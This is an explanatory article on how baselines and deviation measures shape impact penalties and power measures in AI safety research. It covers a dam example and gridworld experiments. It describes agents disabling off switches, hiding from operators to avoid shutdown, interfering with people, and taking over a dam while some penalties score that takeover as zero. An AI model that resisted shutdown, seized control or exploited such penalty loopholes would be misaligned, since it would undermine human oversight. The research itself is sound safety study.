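# How the choice of baseline changes formal measures of AI influence and power

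## Why does measuring an agent's influence require a baseline?

A measure of AI influence is a mathematical rule that assigns a number to how much an artificial agent affects the world, or could affect it. An agent here is any system that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot, or the software that opens the gates of a dam. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons why AI safety researchers want such numbers. First, optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives, and nobody can recognise an AI that is amassing power without some way of measuring it. Second, people may lose control to AI systems gradually, through many transfers that each look unremarkable, and detecting this requires measuring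 the power that people still hold.

The measures fall into four families. Empowerment, introduced in 2005, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to future states. Optimisation power, introduced in 2008, measures how unlikely an agent's success would have been without any optimising. Power-seeking theorems use a measure of how well placed an agent is to pursue a goal, averaged over many goals it might have. Impact measures are penalties that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward so that the agent does its job without disturbing much else.

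These measures differ in purpose and mathematics, but each needs a *baseline*, meaning a reference state, policy or distribution to compare with what the agent does. No course of events is inherently the one with zero influence, so someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice affects which behaviour gets a high score.

### Decision processes

Most of this work uses the same model, the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto describe it as a loop in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook. At each time step, the agent receives the current *state* s and picks an *action* a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include any history that matters for the future. Many versions add a *no-op*, the action of doing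 nothing for one time step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. Sutton and Barto count everything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors. This boundary is convenient, but it becomes awkward once others can inspect or copy the agent.

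A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step to represent the agent's goal. The *value function* of a policy gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows that policy. Measures of power mostly use the optimal value, which is the highest value any policy could achieve, because they concern what an agent could do rather than what it will do.

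*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, ten extra steps shrink a reward to about a third of its size. Without discounting, an agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite total, and so does one that collects 2, so their totals can't be used to rank them. Discounting makes both totals finite. If the process is sure to end, the sum is finite anyway and γ can equal 1.

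### A dam with three actions

A small example makes the measures easier to compare. A town below a dam is dry when the staff switch on an automatic controller. There are four possible outcomes: the town is dry, the town is flooded, the reservoir is drained, or the farmland is flooded.

The controller has three actions. "Wait" is its no-op, after which the town floods with probability 0.9 and stays dry with probability 0.1. "Open the gate" keeps the town dry for certain. "Take over" gives the controller sole control of the dam, after which it can bring about any of the four outcomes for certain.

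Another possible baseline is the world without the controller. If nobody had installed it, a human operator would have been on shift, and would have opened the gate with probability 0.8 and otherwise waited. The town would then have stayed dry with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The town's chance of staying dry is therefore very different with an idle controller than with no controller.

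| | Town dry | Town flooded | Reservoir drained | Farmland flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take over | 0 or 1, as the controller chooses | 0 or 1, as the controller chooses | 0 or 1, as the controller chooses | 0 or 1, as the controller chooses |
| No controller (human operator) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The dam example is a finite decision tree, the setting that Tarsney (2025) uses in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* instead of an endless Markov decision process. In such a tree, a strategy fixes a *lottery*, which is a probability for each final outcome, and a goal assigns a utility to each outcome. The table's rows for "wait" and "open the gate" are each one lottery. "Take over" leads to a second choice, and if the controller may also randomise there, it can produce any lottery over the four outcomes. There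 is no discounting because the example ends after at most two choices. The example doesn't specify the controller's goal because several of the measures are meant for cases where nobody knows it.

### "Changed" and "could achieve"

Suppose the controller opens the gate and the town stays dry. Compared with the moment of switch-on, the controller changed nothing, because the town was already dry. Compared with waiting, it very probably prevented a flood. Compared with the human operator, it made a likely result certain. These answers don't contradict each other, because each uses a different baseline. The claim that the controller changed what happened to the town is therefore incomplete without a baseline.

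Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, define a low-impact action as one that made little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened, so the idea involves a comparison "by its very nature". For a past event, the comparison requires counterfactual reasoning (what would have happened?), and for a future one it requires causal reasoning (what will this action bring about?). Definitions of harm also involve a comparison. On the counterfactual comparative account, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) quantifies this as the expected gain in utility had an AI taken a default decision instead of the one it is considering. The formula takes the default decision as an input, so that decision has to be specified separately.

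Claims about what an agent *could* achieve also need a baseline, even though they seem to concern the agent alone. Suppose the gate is jammed and there is no water behind the dam. The town will stay dry whatever the controller does, so it would be odd to credit the controller with the power to keep it dry. An agent has the power to bring about X only if some other available action would make X less likely. Tarsney accordingly treats power as the ability to influence the *probabilities* of outcomes. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, requires any acceptable measure to track steering rather than luck, meaning how far an agent can make outcomes different, regardless of how good the reachable ones already are.

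Some comparisons of power require no choice of weights. If an agent can reach everything from one position that it can reach from another, and more besides, then the first position gives it at least as much power for every goal. Tarsney and Oberman both define such an order. In the dam example, it ranks "take over" above the other two actions, because sole control leaves open every lottery that waiting or opening the gate would produce. But it cannot rank waiting against opening the gate, since each yields a single lottery and neither contains the other. Oberman's example of two positions that cannot be ranked is a person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile. Tarsney thinks this order rarely if ever ranks real choices, because most actions close off some futures while they open others. Even where inclusion settles who has more power, it doesn't measure how much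 more. Measuring that requires deciding how much each future or goal counts, which again requires a baseline.

Oberman uses both kinds of claim in one model, where an AI can only give advice, such as driving directions, to a person who follows some fraction of it. The person's power is what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever the AI says. The AI's power is the furthest its messages could push the person's states and actions from the course they would have taken with no adviser. Oberman argues against a single definition for both, because it would either count the person's own resourcefulness as the adviser's power or miss a message that changes nothing yet closes off options. The same argument applies to the dam. A controller that takes over and then keeps the town dry produces the same final outcome as one that merely opens the gate. Measuring only what changed would show no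 difference between them, although the first controller was free to flood the town.

### What each family compares

For impact measures, the reference is a state of the world that the designer compares with the actual state.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is essentially the best value an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They acknowledge that it is sensitive to that distribution. For example, if all the reward lies on a state the agent cannot leave, that state has the highest POWER.

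Empowerment is defined without reference to an agent's goals. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the capacity, in the sense of communication theory, of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, this capacity is zero bits if the actions do nothing, and log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably steer the world into any of N distinguishable states. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that only potential actions count, not what the agent actually does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise describe the pattern of actions that achieves the capacity as a way to score a state, not a model of behaviour. Adding to the list of available actions can therefore raise an agent's score even if it behaves exactly as before.

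*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures optimisation power by the result achieved. It starts with a preference ordering over outcomes and calculates how improbable a result at least as good would be "in the absence of optimization". This calculation requires a probability distribution over outcomes without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses an explicit default distribution, which can represent one's beliefs about the outcome if the agent does not act, or if it takes some default action.

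| Family | What receives the score | Baseline | The baseline in the dam example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | The state after the agent has acted | A reference state | The valley at switch-on, or as it would be had the controller waited |
| Power-seeking theorems | The agent's position in a state | A distribution over goals | How likely the controller is to have each possible goal regarding the four outcomes |
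| Empowerment | The agent's position in a state | A set of alternative actions | Everything the controller could do, whether or not it ever does it |
| Optimisation power | The outcome the agent brings about | A distribution over outcomes | How likely each of the four outcomes is without the controller's optimising |

Some evidence suggests that such differences matter in practice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step environments and scored their states by empowerment, by a goal-based measure of power, and by how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. They had excluded in advance the two failures they already knew could make the measures disagree, but the scores were still only correlated, and the measures agreed on the best state about half the time. These environments are too simple to show how large the disagreement would be for a deployed system, but the results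 do rule out treating the measures as rough substitutes.

### The baseline and the deviation measure

Measuring influence requires both a reference state and a rule that turns the difference between that state and the actual state into a number. Krakovna and colleagues therefore divide an impact penalty into a baseline state and a *deviation measure*, which is this rule. The agent receives its task reward minus a weight times the deviation. The weight is meant to allow intended effects. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase and lose a little time, but an agent making an omelette must break eggs, so the reward for the omelette should exceed the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that most proposals in the literature fit this form.

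Separating the baseline from the deviation measure helps with diagnosis, because either can make a penalty go wrong. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the baseline is the source of any incentive to block changes that the agent did not cause, or to undo the agent's own useful work. The deviation measure can cause a different fault. If it depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred.

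Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme case, in which the deviation measure counts displaced mass and an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would register as a trivial effect by comparison. Changing the baseline would not fix this, because the problem is what the deviation measure counts. They also list a third ingredient, a model that predicts effects, arguing that only foreseeable effects should count. Lifting a finger today may alter the weather, and eventually who is born, but nobody would call that a side effect of the gesture.

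In the dam example, two rules can use the same baseline, a dry town and a full reservoir, and still give opposite results. Draining the reservoir may not count under a rule that includes only irreversible changes, since rain will refill it, but it is an enormous change under a rule that counts displaced water.

The other families contain a similar second choice. The goal-based measure in the simulations, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take from Heitzig and Potham, starts with a list of goals and the probability that a person would attain each one if they pursued it. It raises each probability to an exponent, adds the results and takes a logarithm. Suppose one person has an even chance at each of four goals, and another is certain of one goal and has no chance at the rest. With an exponent of 1, the sums are 2 and 1, so the first person has more power. With an exponent of 3, the sums are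 0.5 and 1, so the second person has more power, although the list of goals is the same.

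## What behaviour does each baseline produce in impact measures?

In symbols, an agent trained with an impact measure receives at each time step

task reward − β · d(s; s′)

where s is the state its action led to, s′ is the baseline state for the same moment, d is the deviation measure and β is the weight. The penalty spares designers from listing every object the agent should leave alone. They still have to supply s′, and what they supply changes what the agent learns to do.

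### Three baselines

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the actual world with one in which nobody had successfully switched the AI on. They gave the AI the utility U = u − μR, where u represents its task, R its impact and μ the weight on impact. The comparison needs some chance that the AI stays off, so they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that very occasionally interrupts it. The AI can then estimate the future if the signal arrives and if it fails.

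To restrict R to changes that matter, designers would describe the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values, they would compare its probability with the AI on and with the AI off, and R is the largest difference. Unpredictable effects add little to R. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then tips a very close election, R barely changes, because the election was a toss-up with or without the AI.

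Later researchers mostly use baseline states that a simulator can compute. Here, I(s) is the state that follows s after one no-op. The *starting-state baseline* is s₀, the state of the world when the agent is switched on. The *inaction baseline* at time t is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, found by applying I t times to s₀. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from Armstrong and Levinstein's version, because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. At the dam the difference is large, because without the controller a human operator would be on shift.

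*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) added the *stepwise inaction baseline*. It starts from the agent's actual previous state and replaces only the agent's last action with a no-op, so the baseline state is I(sₜ₋₁). The measure then never penalises doing nothing, and it penalises each effect once.

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about what already serves people's goals. For the starting state, this is how things are arranged when the agent is switched on. For inaction, it is the processes under way at that moment. For stepwise inaction, it is those processes as they keep adjusting to the agent, including the reactions of people nearby.

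Research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not as a standard of good performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) contrasts this with other work that uses a similar reference value to judge how well an agent did. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats the baseline policy as what happens by default, which may be bad. It does not penalize the agent for those bad outcomes because the agent did not cause them. On this view, an idle dam controller that lets the town flood has had no impact.

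### Three deviation measures

Two of the common deviation measures use *reachability*. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum runs over all policies. If the best route takes two steps and γ is 0.9, reachability is 0.81. If γ is 1, distance stops mattering and reachability is the probability that the agent can get there at all.

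*Unreachability* is 1 − R(s; s′), or how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks at every state x in the environment and averages the loss of reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. They illustrate it with a room containing two vases and therefore four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Let the baseline be the state with both intact, and set γ to 1. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach "both intact" or "only the second broken", so it has lost two states out of four and the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it has lost three states and the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

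The *attainable utility* difference replaces states with reward functions. Let Vᵣ(s) be the most value the agent could obtain from state s if it pursued reward function r. The deviation is the average change over a chosen set of n reward functions:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

Turner and colleagues call the resulting method *attainable utility preservation*. They reason that a designer who has given a factory robot the wrong reward can correct the mistake later, unless the robot has already wrecked the equipment. Wrecked equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue varied goals may therefore protect the right goal even if nobody can write it down.

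The two formulas also treat gains differently. Relative reachability, as written, is *truncated*: it replaces every gain with zero and so penalises only losses. The attainable utility formula is *absolute*, so it penalises gains as well. Designers can use either rule with either measure. Turner and colleagues give a reason for penalising gains. An agent that predicts it will be shut down if it does nothing could hide from its operators, which would preserve its ability to pursue almost every goal. Compared with shutdown, this is a gain, so a truncated penalty would be zero and an absolute penalty would be large. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that an absolute penalty also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

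### Inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end two steps later. The vase is still intact just after the action. When it breaks, a no-op at that step would not have saved it, so the baseline also contains a broken vase.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The designer simulates a series of no-ops from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares the two. The vase breaks in the first simulation and survives in the second, so the agent pays when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the simulations at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues include every later step by replacing V(s) with

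(1 − γ) · [V(s) + γV(I(s)) + γ²V(I(I(s))) + …]

The correction can be very large. *Conservative Agency* describes an agent that shuts down unless it disables an off switch within its first two steps. With a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the paper's default discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent takes one no-op first, it can still disable the switch at the next step and attain 249. A single-step comparison therefore penalizes disabling the switch by 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown penalizes it by 250.

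Rollouts are limited because they simulate an agent that never acts again. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent can jump, but the simulation cannot include its preparations for landing. Rollouts can also miss some delayed effects once a task is under way.

### Sushi, vases, boxes and off switches

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and deviation measures in *gridworlds*, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it after every move. Over the first 9,000 of 10,000 training episodes, the rate of random exploration fell steadily from 1 to 0. In the last 1,000, the agent always took the action with the highest estimate in its table. The researchers repeated each run with 20 random seeds.

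Each gridworld also had a performance score, hidden from the agent, on which 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe behaviour. For every penalty in every gridworld, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest average score over the last 100 episodes. A real designer has no such score for choosing a weight, so this procedure favours the penalties. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because they occurred even with the best of the eight weights.

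In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Without a penalty, it usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty, it learned to take the sushi away, a behaviour called *interference*, and scored 0. The sushi was uneaten at the start, and once the person eats it, the agent can never again reach a state where it is uneaten. The agent is penalised for that loss, so it learned to stop the person from eating. Both inaction baselines removed the interference, because the person eats the sushi in those baselines too.

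Krakovna and colleagues (2020) formally define interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some other policy would earn more than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the reward or penalty for side effects remains. They prove that a suitable comparison with the baseline policy removes this incentive in deterministic environments. Random events make the comparison harder, as Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP. If a person comes in to eat the sushi only 10% of the time, the agent should leave the sushi alone on those occasions but should not destroy it on the others. Comparing the outcome with an average over both cases would therefore be wrong in either case.

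The vase test also has a conveyor belt, but here a vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting it off. With the inaction baseline, many penalties led the agent to lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back so that it broke, which is called *offsetting*. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised at every step. The stepwise baseline eliminated offsetting under every deviation measure, because the intact vase becomes part of the baseline after the rescue. The starting-state baseline also prevented it, since the vase was intact at the start.

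Some penalties did not lead to offsetting even with the inaction baseline. When γ was 1, unreachability and loss-only relative reachability gave no penalty for lifting the vase, because the agent could still put it back. The agent therefore had no reason to undo the rescue. Every absolute penalty led to offsetting.

Krakovna has since become less keen on the vase test. She said on AXRP that the problem is partly the task reward, which is given for lifting the vase rather than for having an intact one. In an early version, the agent repeatedly lifted the vase and put it back to collect more reward, so the designers changed the layout to prevent it from catching up with the vase again. She also came to think that some offsetting is desirable, such as closing a door that the agent had to open.

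The box test concerns the deviation measure. A box blocks the agent's way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the far side and cannot restore the original arrangement exactly. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility did nearly as well as possible with every baseline, because a box in a corner rules out many more states than a box that can still move.

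In the off-switch test, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the absolute versions. This fits the argument about shutdown that a loss-only penalty does not count staying on, because staying on is a gain compared with the baseline. With the starting-state baseline, the agent did not disable the switch under any penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tentatively suggest this is because disabling it is irreversible. They have no stepwise results for this test because their rollout code assumed a deterministic environment.

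| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | Interference with relative reachability and attainable utility | No interference | No interference |
| Vase belt | No offsetting | Offsetting with most penalties | No offsetting |
| Box | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails |
| Off switch | Agent leaves the switch alone | Agent disables it under loss-only relative reachability and attainable utility | Not tested by Krakovna and colleagues |

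In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds, including versions of the vase and off-switch tests. The only agent that passed all five combined attainable utility, the stepwise baseline, an absolute penalty and rollouts. Changing the baseline to inaction brought back offsetting, and changing it to the starting state brought back interference. Penalising only losses made the agent disable the off switch.

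With the starting-state baseline, the attainable-utility agent disabled the switch unless the weight exceeded 1, which conflicts with the results of Krakovna and colleagues. This may be because the agents in this comparison used a weight of 0.67, while Krakovna and colleagues selected the best weight for each test from a range of values up to 300.

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and an absolute penalty. If they are right, these two choices matter more than whether the penalty measures states or goals.

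### From gridworlds to larger environments

Gridworlds can show that a penalty gives an agent a bad incentive, because they contain little else that could explain its behaviour. They also reveal errors in informal reasoning about what an agent would do. But the researchers designed each gridworld to expose a fault they already had in mind, so an agent that passes may still have faults that nobody has thought to test for. Krakovna and colleagues present avoiding these faults as a minimum requirement and don't claim to have solved the side effects problem.

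Results on these boards can also be misleading. Unreachability passed the sushi test even with the starting-state baseline, where one would expect it to fail. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artefact, because the agent cannot restore the opening arrangement even if it saves the sushi. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. As the DeepMind summary *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains, it acts like a constant penalty for each move and gives the agent no reason to interfere.

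The experiments also relied on a perfect simulator to compute what would have happened after a no-op. Krakovna said it is unclear what doing nothing means outside a simulation. Exact relative reachability is hard to scale too, because it requires computing the reachability between every pair of states.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested an attainable-utility penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow, die and spread. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. The researchers measured side effects as damage to green cells, comparing the final green pattern with the one that would have evolved naturally. This measure uses something close to an inaction baseline, while the attainable-utility penalty compared each action with a no-op at the same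 step. For comparison, they also trained one agent with no penalty and another with a starting-state baseline, which penalised cells that differed from their initial values.

Attainable utility preservation reduced side effects in all four tasks, by very different amounts. In one task the agent caused 28% of the side effects of the unpenalised agent, and in another 63%, while also earning less reward. In a task that involved removing red cells, the penalty eliminated only a quarter of the side effects. In these three tasks, which were static, the starting-state penalty often prevented more side effects, but its agent earned less reward. In the fourth task, new cells appeared at random. The agent using attainable utility preservation earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of its side effects, while the agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically and usually earned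 nothing.

This matches the pattern from the gridworlds, where the starting-state baseline works until something other than the agent changes the world. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two penalties also used different deviation measures.

Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward function, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. They were surprised that it worked and that four or eight functions worked less well, since adding functions had helped in the gridworlds. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for so many goals that almost any one of them is enough to detect the damage. The agent's behaviour was still sensitive to the penalty's weight. A moderate increase made the agent more cautious, and larger increases made it stop moving. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that a designer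 who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps might go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that does something dangerous.

Recent work still compares the agent's action with a default. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for an agent that should avoid harming its surroundings, because this baseline penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies an attainable-utility-style penalty to language-model agents in coding and text-game tasks, with an option such as deferring or doing nothing as the default.

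Who picks the default also matters when money depends on the measurement. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the side effects of AI agents, fixes the default, or no-op, in a contract. Otherwise an operator could see the charge and then choose the default that made its agent's effect look smallest.

Even an action that only reads information may be a poor substitute for a no-op. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies cases in which reading a piece of information permanently prevents an agent from making a change it needs to make. It observes that recent tests of tool-using language-model agents focus on actions that change something and treat reading as a wasted step at worst.

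### Scoring the dam

In the dam example, the simplest deviation measure adds up the differences in probability across the four outcomes, then halves the sum so that the maximum is 1. This is called the total variation distance. If the controller opens the gate, the chance of a dry town is 1, compared with 0.1 had it waited, and the chance of a flooded town is 0, compared with 0.9. The score is therefore (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. The inaction and stepwise baselines are the same here because the controller is making its first move.

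The attainable utility scores use four reward functions, one for each outcome: town dry, town flooded, reservoir drained and farmland flooded. Each function is worth 1 if its outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. In that order, waiting gives attainable utilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0. Opening the gate gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, and taking over gives 1 for all four.

If nobody installed the controller, there is no agent whose attainable utility one could calculate, so the scores for that baseline use the values that result without it, which are 0.82, 0.18, 0 and 0. The starting-state baseline uses the values the controller could attain when it is switched on. All four are 1, because it could already choose to take over at that point.

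| Deviation measure and baseline | Wait | Open the gate | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, starting state | 0.9 | 0 | Depends on its next choice |
| Outcomes, idle controller | 0 | 0.9 | Depends on its next choice |
| Outcomes, never installed | 0.72 | 0.18 | Depends on its next choice |
| Attainable utility, all changes, idle controller | 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Attainable utility, all changes, never installed | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
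| Attainable utility, all changes, options at the start | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, losses only, idle controller | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |

The outcome scores rank waiting and opening the gate in opposite orders depending on the baseline. None of these scores can distinguish taking over from the other actions if the controller then keeps the town dry.

Attainable utility can single out a takeover. When all changes are counted, taking over scores 0.75 against both the idle controller and the world without a controller. The two scores match because the four probabilities in any lottery add up to 1 and taking over raises all four values to 1, so the total change is always 3 and the average is 3/4.

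The baseline still affects whether the controller protects the town. Suppose its task reward is 1 for a dry town and 0 otherwise. With the idle baseline and all changes counted, opening the gate is worth 1 − 0.45β and waiting is worth 0.1. If the weight β is above 2, waiting is better, and the town probably floods. With the never-installed baseline, opening the gate is worth 1 − 0.09β and waiting is worth 0.1 − 0.36β. Opening is then better at any weight, because the human operator usually opens the gate and a controller that does the same changes little.

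Taking over scores zero in two rows. In the row for options at the start, the controller could already take over before its first move, so taking over preserves all its options. Waiting and opening the gate both give up the option to take over, so each incurs a penalty of 0.75 for restraint. The zero applies only to the first move. When the controller then settles on one outcome, it gives up the other three and also incurs 0.75.

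In the loss-only row, the controller has little control in the baseline and complete control after taking over the dam. None of the four attainable utilities falls, so the penalty is zero. Opening the gate gets a penalty of 0.225, because the controller can no longer bring about a flood that would have happened with probability 0.9. On the first move, taking over the dam is therefore penalised less than opening the gate.

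Both zeros are possible because relative reachability and attainable utility are what Naiff and Goel call *indexical measures*, which depend on what one particular agent could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. When the controller takes over, the human operator loses all control of the dam, but the calculation doesn't include the operator's options. An absolute penalty applies to this takeover only because the controller's own power rises at the same time, so a controller that handed the dam to another machine might avoid the penalty.

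## Can one baseline avoid every bad incentive?

In the gridworlds, the stepwise inaction baseline prevented both interference and offsetting, and by 2020 most researchers considered it the best choice. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) argued that this baseline never gives an agent a reason to undo its own effects, including the dangerous ones, and that better simulation cannot fix this.

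### The red light and the open door

Krakovna's main example is a car that has to drive along a straight road from A to B and is rewarded for arriving. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed, so doing nothing means driving on. The agent uses the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if it never acted again.

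At A, the car is parked. If the agent accelerates, the pedestrian dies in the rollout from the moving car but survives in the rollout from the parked car. The agent therefore receives a penalty P as soon as it accelerates.

The car is now approaching the light. If the agent does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. That outcome is the baseline for the next action, so the no-op has zero deviation. Braking saves the pedestrian but departs from the baseline, so the agent probably incurs a second penalty, Q.

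The agent's total penalty is P if it runs the light and P + Q if it brakes. It was penalized for the death when it accelerated, and preventing the death doesn't cancel that penalty. A penalty that counts only losses might reduce Q to zero, but the agent would still run the light because stopping delays its reward.

The inaction baseline gives the right answer here because it compares each outcome with one in which the car never left A and the pedestrian reached the other side. Hitting the pedestrian is then a large deviation, which the agent can avoid by stopping.

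In a second example, which involves no emergency, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. From then on, the stepwise baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no reason to close it, and strangers can walk in. Under the inaction baseline, the door would have stayed shut, so the agent closes it behind itself.

Closing the door, braking at the light, and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt to break are all offsetting, since each undoes something the agent did. Krakovna argues that the vase case differs because the effect being undone is part of the task. Saving the vase was the goal, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the store. None of the standard baselines contains that information. The stepwise baseline rules out all offsetting, and the inaction baseline encourages all of it. The starting-state baseline avoids this dilemma but brings back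 the incentive to interfere.

### Moving the problem into the reward

To fix this, Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the task's results. The designer rewards every state in which the task remains done, instead of the moment the agent completes it.

Let D be the deviation at each step while the vase is intact, and β the weight on the penalty. If the only reward is for lifting the vase, the agent receives a penalty of βD at every later step while the vase is intact, so it does better by offsetting. If it instead receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, it gets 1 − βD per step by keeping the vase safe and 0 by letting it break, so it keeps the vase safe as long as βD is less than 1.

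This assumes that the reward covers every result the task was meant to achieve. Krakovna considers that reasonable because a task reward is supposed to describe what the agent should do, and only the list of things it should not do is too long to write out. But impact penalties were appealing partly because they might limit the damage from a badly specified reward. If a designer rewards only lifting the vase, the agent again has an incentive to offset the effects of doing so.

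For designers who can't write such a reward, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline becomes the world with the vase off the belt, followed by no-ops. This version requires sparse rewards, with no *shaping terms* (small rewards for progress along the way). If the car earned a small reward for getting up to speed, the baseline would restart with a moving car, and running the light would become the default again. The designer still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch delayed effects.

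The inaction baseline also has the practical drawback that an agent must know how many steps have passed since the start to compute it, whereas it can compute the stepwise baseline from its previous state alone. One of Krakovna's solutions is to compute a single penalty at the start by simulating the agent's whole policy and comparing the result with a simulation of doing nothing. This requires a complete model of the environment, while an inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

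Long simulations are also unreliable in chaotic environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a game of living cells, warns that a single state does not work as an inaction baseline there, because doing nothing can lead to many different states. The game therefore scores side effects by comparing the distribution of outcomes when the agent acts with the distribution when it does not.

Naiff and Goel raise a different objection to the inaction baseline. An agent may have had a large effect before it began to reason about impact, or because some other incentive outweighed the penalty. Under this baseline, it should then reverse that effect as far as possible, even if the reversal does harm. For example, if the agent laid a road and people have since built houses around it, tearing up the road would still bring the world closer to the baseline.

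### Paying to give up an option

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2017 proposal on low-impact AI, found that all three baselines can make an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. This is a weakness because the agent can lose reward to its environment without gaining anything useful in return.

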